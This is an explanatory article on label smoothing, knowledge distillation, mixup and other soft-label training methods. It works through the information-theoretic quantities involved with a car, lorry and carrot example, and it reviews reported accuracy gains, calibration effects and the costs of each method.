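# Label smoothing, knowledge distillation and other ways of modifying training labels: can information theory explain why they improve accuracy?

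## What are soft labels, and which ideas from information theory are needed to study them?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or recordings into speech sounds. Developers usually build one by giving a neural network many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. An ordinary label names one class. Written as a probability distribution, it assigns probability 1 to that class and 0 to all the others, and researchers call it a hard label or a one-hot label.

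A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. Label smoothing creates soft labels with a fixed formula that mixes each hard label with an even distribution. In knowledge distillation, the soft labels are the output probabilities of a "teacher" network, which a "student" network learns to match. Both methods often make the trained classifier more accurate. Researchers still dispute why, and several proposed explanations use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948.

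A small example makes the quantities concrete. A classifier has to tell cars, lorries and carrots apart, and the photograph in question shows a car. The classes follow a remark by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, that a network may give a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Three possible labels for the photograph, with the classes in the order car, lorry, carrot, are:

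- the hard label, (1, 0, 0);
- the smoothed label with weight α = 0.1, which is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033);
- a teacher's label, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01).

Smoothing keeps nine tenths of the hard label and divides the remaining tenth equally among all three classes, including the car, so the car gets 0.933. The lorry and the carrot get equal shares, whereas in the teacher's label the lorry is nine times as probable as the carrot.

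### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Logits of 4.5, 2.2 and 0 have exponentials of about 90, 9 and 1, so softmax gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), the teacher's label above. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Distillation often divides the logits by a temperature τ first. With τ = 2, the same logits give the more even (0.703, 0.223, 0.074).

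Finite logits never give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a network training on hard labels can always lower its loss further by widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest when this gap is ln 28, or about 3.3.

The loss that training minimises is normally the cross-entropy between the label p and the output q:

H(p,q) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ

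Suppose a half-trained network outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the car. Under the hard label, only the first term contributes to the loss, which is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.737 bits. How the network divides the other 0.4 between lorry and carrot has no effect. Under the teacher's label, all three terms contribute, and the loss is 0.853 bits.

The label also sets the direction of each training step. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy pushes each logit in proportion to qₖ − pₖ, the label's probability minus the network's own, and all the methods in this field work through that difference. For the half-trained network, the differences for the three logits are +0.40, −0.30 and −0.10 with the hard label, and +0.30, −0.21 and −0.09 with the teacher's label.

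Users want a model to have high accuracy, the share of correct answers, on inputs that were not used in training. Hinton and colleagues point out that training instead rewards a model for achieving a low loss on examples it has already seen. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly and still do badly on new photographs.

A proved bound links the error rate to cross-entropy, but it is loose. Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification*, consider a classifier that draws its answer at random from its output distribution. If class k has true probability pₖ for a given input and the classifier gives it probability qₖ, the chance of a wrong answer is Σₖ pₖ(1 − qₖ). Because 1 − qₖ is never more than −ln qₖ, the error rate cannot exceed the average cross-entropy between the true class probabilities and the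 output. Real classifiers pick the most probable class instead, and for them the bound is K times larger, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes, the cross-entropy would have to fall below 0.01 (in natural-log units) before the bound on the error rate dropped below 100%. The theorem therefore gives a reason to minimise cross-entropy, but it is of little use for predicting accuracy.

It also concerns the true class probabilities, which are normally unknown. Ordinary training uses the hard label in their place, and distillation uses the teacher's output.

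### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a single distribution:

H(p) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(1/pₖ)

log₂(1/pₖ) is the surprise of outcome k, which is large for a rare outcome and zero for one that is certain to happen. Entropy is the average surprise. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains the unit, the bit, with a race between eight horses. Four of them have winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have a chance of 1/64 each. Reporting the winner with a fixed-length code takes 3 bits. A code with short words for the favourites and long ones for the outsiders uses 2 bits on average, which is the entropy of the race. No code that a receiver can reliably decode has a shorter average length.

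The hard label has an entropy of 0 bits, the smoothed label about 0.42 and the teacher's label about 0.52. The maximum for three classes is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability. Swapping the probabilities of the lorry and the carrot in the teacher's label would leave its entropy at about 0.52 bits, although the label would then be a poor one for most cars.

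Comparing two distributions takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from p with a code designed for q. Hohm (2026) proves in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* that it is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence from the hard label to the teacher's label is 0.15 bits, but in the other direction it is infinite, because the hard label gives zero probability to two classes that the teacher considers possible.

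The surprise log₂(1/qₖ) equals log₂(1/pₖ) + log₂(pₖ/qₖ). Averaging both sides over p gives the relation that connects all three quantities:

H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

For the half-trained network with output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the numbers in bits are:

| Label | Cross-entropy | Entropy of the label | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1, 0, 0) | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Smoothed (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) | 0.856 | 0.420 | 0.436 |
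| Teacher's (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.853 | 0.516 | 0.337 |

Training changes q but not the label, so the entropy column does not change. As Hohm notes, minimising the cross-entropy is then the same as minimising the divergence, and training on a fixed soft label pulls the network's output towards that label. Losses under different labels are therefore not comparable. A student that matches its teacher perfectly still has a loss of 0.516 bits on this photograph, while a network with the same loss on a hard label would be fairly unsure.

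### Information about the input, and about its class

Everything so far concerns one photograph. The remaining quantities need a whole population of them: let X be a photograph drawn at random, Y its true class, and Ŷ a label drawn from the network's output for X. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Ŷ) = H(X) − H(X|Ŷ)

Here H(X|Ŷ) is the average entropy that remains in X once Ŷ is known. The mutual information I(X;Ŷ) is symmetric and never negative. As *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) sets out, it is also the average divergence between the network's output for a particular photograph and its mean output over all photographs. It is zero if the network gives every photograph the same output.

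Conditional mutual information asks the same question once the class is already known:

I(X;Ŷ|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Ŷ,Y)

I(X;Ŷ|Y) measures how much the output reveals about the photograph beyond its true class. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one dog in a jungle and another in a desert. The class is the same but the surroundings differ, and a network's output may or may not reflect the difference. Yang and colleagues show that I(X;Ŷ|Y) equals the average divergence between each output and the mean output of its class, so it measures how widely the outputs for a class, such as cars, spread around their mean. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) also uses this average-divergence form.

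Suppose half of all car photographs look faintly like lorries and get the teacher's output (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The other half, perhaps orange cars, look faintly like carrots and get (0.90, 0.01, 0.09). The mean output for cars is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the KL divergence from each half's output to this mean is 0.053 bits. If lorries and carrots follow the same pattern, I(X;Ŷ|Y) is 0.053 bits. A network that reproduced the smoothed labels exactly would give all images in a class the same output, so its conditional mutual information would be zero.

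The last tool is the data processing inequality. If C depends on A only through B, then

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B)

so no processing of B, however clever, yields more information about A than B already held. A trained classifier fits the pattern, because the network receives the photograph and not its label: Y and Ŷ are connected only through X. Its output therefore cannot carry more information about the class than the photograph does.

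Bédard proves the inequality by expanding one mutual information in two ways, and the same move gives an identity that much of the work on soft labels relies on. Take the information that the photograph and its class jointly carry about the output:

I(X,Y;Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(X;Ŷ|Y)

I(X,Y;Ŷ) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(Y;Ŷ|X)

The final term is zero, since once the photograph is fixed its true class has no further influence on the output. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves

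I(X;Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(X;Ŷ|Y)

What an output reveals about the input splits, with nothing left over, into what it reveals about the class and what it reveals about everything else. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, derives the same identity for any internal representation that a network computes from its input. With the three classes equally common, three networks that reproduce the three kinds of label exactly would score as follows, in bits:

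| Network's outputs | About the input | About the class | Beyond the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 1.165 | 1.165 | 0 |
| Teacher's | 1.069 | 1.016 | 0.053 |

All three networks put the right class first every time, so their accuracy is identical. But the information Ŷ carries about the class falls by a third from the top row to the bottom, because Ŷ is a single random draw and softer outputs make noisier draws. For a car, the teacher's full list of probabilities shows which half it belongs to, which is one full bit of information beyond the class, while a single draw gives only 0.053 bits. Arguments about how much "information" a soft label holds often depend on whether people mean a single draw or the full list.

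Researchers also disagree about whether the quantity in the last column is desirable. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020) calls it "redundant information", and Fischer trains networks to minimize it. This follows the idea of the information bottleneck, which is to keep the information in the input that is relevant to the label and discard the rest. Ye and colleagues call the same quantity "contextual information" and train teachers to have more of it. The identity does not resolve this disagreement, but a good classifier and a good teacher could well need different amounts.

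### Why the gain is puzzling

In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits with ordinary hard labels, and it made 146 errors on the test set. A larger network made 67. They then trained the small network again on the same images and labels, but also trained it to match the larger network's outputs at a temperature of 20, and its errors fell to 74.

The data processing inequality implies that the new labels should have added little information. A teacher computes its outputs from the training data, the image being labelled and some random numbers, and computation cannot create information about the world that its inputs lacked. In this experiment, however, the large network had also trained on images shifted by up to two pixels. Its labels could therefore pass on its designers' knowledge that a shifted 7 is still a 7 to the small network, which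 never saw a shifted image. This may explain part of the gain.

Extra information in the labels cannot explain why networks trained on smoothed labels are often more accurate. A smoothed label is a fixed function of the hard label, and choosing the class with the largest entry recovers the hard label, so the two hold exactly the same information about the photograph being classified.

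## How do the main methods change the labels, and how much accuracy do they add?

Most of the methods fit one formula. Take the hard label h, choose another distribution r(x) over the classes, and mix the two:

new label = (1 − α) × h + α × r(x)

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, writes ordinary smoothing in this form and lists several later methods that choose r or α differently. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss splits in the same proportions:

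H(new label, q) = (1 − α) H(h, q) + α H(r, q)

So any of these methods is both a change of label and ordinary training with an added pull towards r.

| Method | r(x) | What r or α depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 1/K for every class | Nothing |
| Unigram smoothing | Each class's share of the training labels | The dataset |
| Online label smoothing | The network's own average output for a class | The true class |
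| Label Smoothing++ | Learned probabilities for the wrong classes | The true class |
| Structural label smoothing | 1/K for every class, with a varying α | The region the example lies in |
| Distillation at τ = 1 | The teacher's output | The individual example |
| Human label distributions (α = 1) | The share of people who chose each class | The individual example |

### Label smoothing and its variants

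Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* to curb overfitting and limit the gaps between logits, which hard labels push ever wider. A network with very large gaps is slow to adapt because the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1 in size. Szegedy and colleagues tested the method with α = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct class then gets a label of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit is higher than each of the others by ln 9001, or about 9.1.

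A random procedure gives the same labels on average: keep the true label nine times in ten, and otherwise draw a class at random. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020), in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, use this equivalence to argue that smoothing distorts the data most where classes hardly overlap. Labels there are nearly always right, and smoothing treats some of them as wrong. Their method keeps r uniform but varies the strength. It groups the training examples into clusters and estimates the Bayes error of each, meaning the error rate of the best possible classifier. The estimate comes from joining the examples into the shortest possible tree and counting the links between different classes. Cluster c then gets the strength

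α_c = α + (β/2)(d̄ − d_c), with d_c = |1 − R_c K/(K−1)|

Here R_c is the estimated Bayes error, d̄ is the size-weighted average of d over all clusters, and β controls how much the strengths can differ. The distance d_c is 1 where the classes do not overlap and 0 where even the best classifier can only guess, so ambiguous regions get more smoothing. To check this, Li and colleagues reversed the assignment on synthetic data, giving the ambiguous clusters the least smoothing. With an average strength of 0.2 and β = 0.5, the error rate was 24.5% with the intended assignment, 25.0% with uniform smoothing and 25.6% with the reversed assignment. Without smoothing, it was 24.8%.

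Other variants change r instead. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes a uniform r for treating a cat as no more similar to a dog than to a car. Its method, online label smoothing, uses a uniform r only for the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After each epoch, it sets r for each class to the network's average output during that epoch on the images of that class it classified correctly.

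This method's weakness is that r follows the network's outputs, which approach hard labels as the network fits its training data. In *Label Smoothing++*, Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li (2024) saw the online labels become hard again on a dataset of clothing images. Their method fixes the true class at 0.9 and learns, for each class, how to divide the remaining 0.1 among the others. Ordinary cross-entropy would push all of that 0.1 onto a single wrong class, so they train r with the reversed cross-entropy, H(q, new label), and use the ordinary one only for the network.

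People can also supply r. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 online workers classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, and published them as CIFAR-10H. An image that 45 people call a cat and 6 call a dog gets the label 0.88 cat, 0.12 dog. This is the only method in the table that always adds new observations of the images. Paying each worker $1.50 cost nearly $3,900 in total, so covering all of ImageNet at the same rate would cost over $450,000.

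### Distillation, step by step

In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and a colleague compressed an ensemble of models into one small model. According to Hinton and colleagues, Caruana's group had the small model match the large one's logits, minimising the squared difference, and could do this on unlabelled data. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) describes Hinton's method as similar in principle. What Hinton and colleagues added was the temperature:

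1. Train the teacher, which can be one large network or the averaged outputs of several.
2. Run it on every training example and divide its logits by τ before the softmax, giving soft labels p^τ.
3. Train the student to match p^τ, dividing the student's logits by the same τ.
4. Add the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label, computed at temperature 1.
5. After training, use the student at temperature 1.

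With q for the student's output at temperature 1 and q^τ for its output at temperature τ, the full loss is

L = (1 − α) H(h, q) + α τ² H(p^τ, q^τ)

Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard-label term. They keep the term because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and it helps if the student errs towards the right answer. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, a review by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the loss as H(h, q) + λ D(p^τ‖q^τ). The two versions have the same minimum if λ = ατ²/(1 − α).

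At τ = 1, the distillation loss is cross-entropy against a mixture of the hard label and the teacher's output, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out. At other temperatures, the two terms of the loss use different versions of the student's output, so distillation fits the general formula only loosely.

The factor τ² compensates for a side effect of the temperature. The gradient of H(p^τ, q^τ) on the student's logit zₖ is

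(1/τ)(qₖ^τ − pₖ^τ)

One factor of 1/τ is visible. The other comes from the difference in brackets, because a high temperature makes both distributions nearly even. For large τ, exp(z/τ) is about 1 + z/τ. If the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v each sum to zero, the gradient becomes approximately

(zₖ − vₖ) / (Kτ²)

The half-trained network from the car example outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The gradient on the car's logit is −0.30 at τ = 1 but only −0.005 at τ = 10, so the hard-label term would dominate. Multiplying the smaller gradient by τ² = 100 makes it −0.50. This correction is rough, but it lets an experimenter change the temperature without also resetting α.

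The same approximation shows that distillation at a very high temperature amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, so the older method is a special case. Lower temperatures give less weight to classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability. Hinton and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether the logits of these classes are mostly noise or hold useful knowledge. On handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8. Students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, perhaps because they were too small to learn about the unlikely classes as well.

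### The confidence penalty and mixup

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, leave the hard label alone and reward the network for uncertainty directly:

L = H(h, q) − β H(q)

This "confidence penalty" is closely related to label smoothing. If u is the uniform distribution, then H(q) = log K − D(q‖u), so the penalty adds βD(q‖u) to the loss, up to a constant. Label smoothing adds a multiple of D(u‖q), the same divergence with its arguments swapped.

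The direction of the divergence matters when probabilities are very small. Suppose the network lowers the carrot's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to the car's. D(u‖q) rises by 2.2 bits, while D(q‖u) rises by less than 0.1. Smoothing therefore discourages the network from ruling out any class, however implausible, while the confidence penalty mostly limits the leading class's probability.

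Mixup changes the inputs too. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blend two random training examples, pixel by pixel in the case of images, and blend their labels in the same proportions:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ

A picture that is 70% car and 30% lorry gets the label (0.7, 0.3, 0). The proportion λ is drawn at random from a Beta(a, a) distribution, where a small a keeps most blends close to one of the originals. Blending only images of the same class, which leaves the labels hard, did not produce the gains, so blending pictures is evidently not enough by itself. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of soft labels from that of mixing different classes.

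### How large are the gains?

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) made one of the more careful measurements of plain label smoothing. They tuned each loss function separately and used each to train eight copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Smoothing raised the average ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found no change on ImageNet with a different network. The table gives error rates in per cent for these and other experiments. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

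| Method | Data and network | Hard labels | New method | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | ImageNet, Inception-v2 | 23.1 | 22.8 | Not given | Szegedy and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 8 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 19.1 | 19.1 | Not given | Müller and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.21 | 21.20 | 3 | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
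| Online smoothing | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21.21 | 20.65 | 3 | Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Structural smoothing | CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 5 | Li and colleagues |
| Label Smoothing++ | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 16.0 | 14.9 | Not given | Chhabra and colleagues |
| Human labels | CIFAR-10, average of 8 networks | 16.5 | 15.5 | 10 per network | Peterson and colleagues |
| Confidence penalty | CIFAR-10, 40-layer DenseNet | 7.04 | 6.77 | Not given | Pereyra and colleagues |
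| Mixup | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 22.1 | Not given | Zhang, Cisse and colleagues |
| Distillation | Speech sounds, 10-network teacher | 41.1 | 39.2 | Not given | Hinton and colleagues |

Rows from different sources are not comparable, because the training recipes differ. Several of the gains are small enough to doubt. The original gain from label smoothing was 0.3 points on about 48,000 test images, and sampling alone gives each network's accuracy a standard error of about 0.19 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the measured difference somewhat more precise than those standard errors suggest. The gain from structural smoothing is about the size of the spread between runs. Li and colleagues also chose β by its error in a first run and then included that run in the average, which biases the comparison towards their method.

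Distillation has a more solid result on a large task. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of a speech network on about 2,000 hours of English, or about 700 million examples. Averaging their predictions raised the share of audio frames classified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student the size of one of these networks reached 60.8%. The student kept more than 80% of the ensemble's gain and took a tenth of the computation to run. The word error rate improved less, from 10.9% to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student.

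The human labels helped more when the test images were less like the training images. On a test set of related but different objects, such as zebras in place of horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks had only 9,000 training images, so their accuracy was low for CIFAR-10 even on ordinary test images.

The gain from plain smoothing varies a great deal from task to task. Chhabra and colleagues compared it with hard labels across several media, using a common setup. Smoothing raised accuracy by 3.9 points for a video network on a dataset of human actions (45.9% to 49.7%), but by only 0.1 for the language model BERT on news articles (94.4% to 94.5%). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that plain smoothing cut the error rate by an average of 1.1 points on bird species, flowers, cars and aircraft, while online smoothing cut it by 2.0.

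These methods also often fail to improve accuracy. Besides the two rows in the table that show no gain, label smoothing made ResNet-34 slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues tried three strengths of smoothing with MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-10, and none helped once the network used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training. Mixup raised the error of a small speech-command network from 10.3% to as much as 11.3%, but lowered that of a larger one from 4.6% to 3.4%.

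Part of this variation seems to come from overlap with other regularisers, techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. In English-to-German translation, Pereyra and colleagues found that smoothing added about 1.2 points of BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations. When the network already used dropout, which switches off random units during training, smoothing added only 0.1. On CIFAR-10, neither the confidence penalty nor dropout gave any gain once they added altered copies of the images to the training data. The overlap is only partial, though, because on a small collection of recorded speech, smoothing cut the average error rate over five runs from 23.2% to 21.6% in a network that already used dropout.

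The gains are much larger when some training labels are wrong. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, the error rate was 47.1% with hard labels, 44.0% with plain smoothing and 38.9% with online smoothing. With half the labels in CIFAR-10 replaced at random, mixup cut the final error rate from 44.6% to 12.7%. A network trained on hard labels eventually memorises the wrong labels, and these methods make memorising them more difficult.

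Other changes to training can produce gains of this size with hard labels. Kornblith and colleagues reached 77.9% on ImageNet by replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and 77.7% by penalising large weights in the last layer more strongly, compared with 77.6% for label smoothing. Anyone who explains smoothing by a special property of soft labels also has to explain these results.

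### What do the methods cost?

Distillation requires a trained teacher and an extra run of that teacher on every example, while smoothing adds almost no computation. The drawbacks of smoothing appear when people use the network for something other than predicting the most likely class.

Label smoothing can make a network's confidence match its accuracy more closely. Müller and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the two. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.05 cut this error from 0.150 to 0.024. Dividing the hard-label network's logits by 1.9 after training cut it slightly further, to 0.021.

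Good average calibration does not guarantee that a network is less confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person relies on this difference in confidence. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and a street-scene model with different values of α, keeping everything else the same. In every case, smoothing made confidence a worse guide to which answers were correct. When the networks were allowed an error rate of at most 1% on the ImageNet photographs they answered, those trained with smoothing could answer almost none.

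They trace the problem to the gradient. Let P be the true probability that the network's top class is correct. With K classes, smoothing lowers the average target for the top class by α(P − 1/K), which adds the same amount to the downward push on its logit. With three classes and α = 0.1, the extra push is 0.066 when P = 0.99 and 0.017 when P = 0.5. Smoothing therefore reduces confidence more for answers that are probably right than for doubtful ones. Rescaling each example's logits by their overall size after training recovers most of the lost performance. The problem is easy to miss because smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers do not mention using it.

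Smoothed networks are also less useful as a starting point for other tasks, unless the whole network is retrained. Kornblith and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier on the last internal layer for each of eight new datasets. Smoothing lowered accuracy on seven of them, including a drop from 60.3% to 54.8% on car models. Only pet breeds improved, from 92.0% to 92.9%. When they retrained the whole network on each new task, accuracy averaged 86.2% with hard labels and 86.3% with smoothed ones. The loss of accuracy comes mostly from the last few layers. Those layers also produce a teacher's soft labels, and Müller and colleagues found that smoothed teachers train worse students.

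## Does a soft label carry more information than a hard one?

Hinton and colleagues argued in 2015 that soft labels with high entropy provide "much more information per training case" than hard ones and make the gradient vary less from one example to the next. Both effects should let a student model learn from far less data. The reduced variation in the gradient is also the starting point of a separate, statistical explanation of distillation.

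"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" measures the effect by training its earlier speech network, which has 85 million parameters, on only 3% of the data, about 20 million examples.

| Training data | Labels | Accuracy on training frames | Accuracy on test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hard | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | Hard | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the network overfitted so badly that training had to be stopped at its peak accuracy of 44.5%. It converged to 57.0% with soft labels and didn't need early stopping.

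However, the soft labels came from a network that had trained on the full dataset. Labels on 3% of the data could therefore pass on regularities that the teacher had found in the other 97%. The experiment can't separate this effect from any benefit of softness itself.

Another experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests that a student can learn a lot from the small probabilities in a teacher's labels. They removed every 3 from the student's training set of handwritten digits, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" in the teacher's labels for other digits. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for 3s, the constant added to that class's logit, was too low. With a higher bias, it misclassified only 14, but they chose the size of the increase on the test set itself, so this figure is optimistic.

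### Entropy is not information

Entropy measures how evenly a single label spreads its probability, but the information a label carries about its example depends on how labels differ between examples. Higher entropy therefore does not show that a label carries more information about its example. If every photograph had the label (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), each label would have the maximum entropy but carry no information about its photograph.

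Let L be the complete list of probabilities that goes with a photograph X. If the photograph determines its list, then

I(X;L) = H(L)

where H(L) is the uncertainty about which list will turn up. The entropy within each list does not enter into it. With cars, lorries and carrots equally common, there are three possible lists, whether the labels are hard or smoothed, so H(L) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The teacher that splits each class into two halves uses six lists, and its labels hold log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits.

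A real teacher gives almost every photograph its own list of class probabilities. *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression* (2025) estimates that encoding one soft label for ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 15,456 bits, against about 10 for a hard label. Many of those bits may only record meaningless decimals, so these figures don't show that a soft label carries 1,500 times more useful information. The student already has the photograph but lacks a good rule for getting from photographs to classes, so a soft label helps only to the extent that it reveals something about that rule.

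Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, tried to separate the effect of entropy from that of information. They saved a teacher at many points during its training and used each version to label small training sets. Late in training the teacher's accuracy levelled off, but the entropy of its labels kept falling, and its students got worse. To test whether the lost entropy explained this, they raised the temperature of each version's labels on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The students improved, which suggests that softness helped, but the version that had been best at τ = 1 was still the best, which suggests that the content of the labels mattered too.

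Swapping one of the larger probabilities in a soft label with the smallest one doesn't change the label's entropy. But in one experiment, swapping the top probabilities in each label made students significantly less accurate.

### Counting comparisons

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, propose a way to count what labels reveal. They treat each example as a point in a space where similar things lie close together, and each class as the centre of its examples. The learner has to recover the layout of the n examples and K centres from comparisons of the form "x is nearer to y than to z". Any three points allow three such comparisons, so the total is

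3 × C(n+K, 3) = (n+K)(n+K−1)(n+K−2)/2

where C(n+K, 3) is the number of ways to choose three points.

A hard label marks the nearest centre, which settles two kinds of comparison:

- The example is nearer to its own centre than to each of the other K − 1. Over all examples, this gives n(K − 1).
- Each centre is nearer to its own examples than to those of other classes. With n/K examples per class, one centre gives (n/K)(n − n/K) comparisons, and all K centres give n²(1 − 1/K).

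The total for hard labels is n(K − 1) + n²(1 − 1/K).

In a soft label, a class has a higher probability the nearer its centre is. Soft labels therefore provide complete rankings:

- Each label ranks all K centres by their distance from the example, which settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Over all examples, this gives nK(K − 1)/2.
- For each class, the labels rank all n examples by their distance from its centre. Over all classes, this gives Kn(n − 1)/2.

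These add up to Kn(K + n − 2)/2. A uniformly smoothed label gives every wrong class the same probability, so it determines only the comparisons that the hard label does.

| Examples and classes | Hard labels | Soft labels | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 10, K = 10 | 180 (5.3%) | 900 (26.3%) | 3,420 |
| n = 1,000, K = 10 | 909,000 (0.18%) | 5,040,000 (0.98%) | About 514 million |

Sucholutsky and colleagues use the percentages to predict how well a learner will perform. With K classes and one example per class, the percentage for soft labels is K/(4K − 2), which never drops below 25%. The percentage for hard labels is 1/(2K − 1), which shrinks towards zero as classes are added. With 100 classes, it is 0.5%, compared with 25.1% for soft labels. With many examples per class, both percentages shrink in proportion to 1/n. They suggest that this similarity may explain why hard labels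 work so well on very large datasets.

That last step is doubtful. Soft labels still give roughly K/2 times as many comparisons as hard labels however large n gets, so the count alone is no reason to expect the advantage to fade.

A likelier reason is that many of the comparisons follow from others, so on average they carry less than one bit each. If x is nearer to a than to b, and nearer to b than to c, it must be nearer to a than to c. A ranking of ten centres determines 45 comparisons, but there are only 10! possible rankings, so it carries at most 21.8 bits. A ranking of 1,000 examples determines 499,500 comparisons but carries at most about 8,500 bits. Sucholutsky and colleagues count what a naive learner would recover without combining comparisons in this way. With plenty of examples, a better learner can probably infer from hard labels much of what soft labels would have added.

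They tested their predictions in simulations with 3 to 90 examples and classes, placed as points in spaces of 5, 25 and 125 dimensions. An algorithm reconstructed the layout from each set of comparisons, and they correlated the reconstructed similarities with the true ones. As predicted, labels that settled a larger share of the comparisons led to better reconstructions. But the simulations covered only correct labels, because these soft labels were computed from the true distances.

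Sucholutsky and colleagues collected 49,500 judgments of how similar two images were, using 200 ambiguous images from CIFAR-10. They then tried to recover these similarities from several kinds of label, including the vote shares in CIFAR-10H, labels from people who set a slider for each of the ten classes, and uniformly smoothed labels. Uniform smoothing did not help, but softer human labels generally worked better, up to a point. Beyond that point the results got worse, perhaps partly because the softest labels contained more errors.

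Training classifiers on the labels gave a less clear result. With eight images per class, the cross-entropy on unseen images was 2.20 with hard labels and 2.12 with slider labels, in natural-log units. Uniform smoothing with about the same average softness gave 2.13, so almost all of the gain required no extra information about the images. All three values are close to 2.30, the cross-entropy of a model that gives every class the same probability. With 80 images per class, the cross-entropy was 1.80 with hard labels, 1.71 with the same smoothing and 1.67 with the vote shares.

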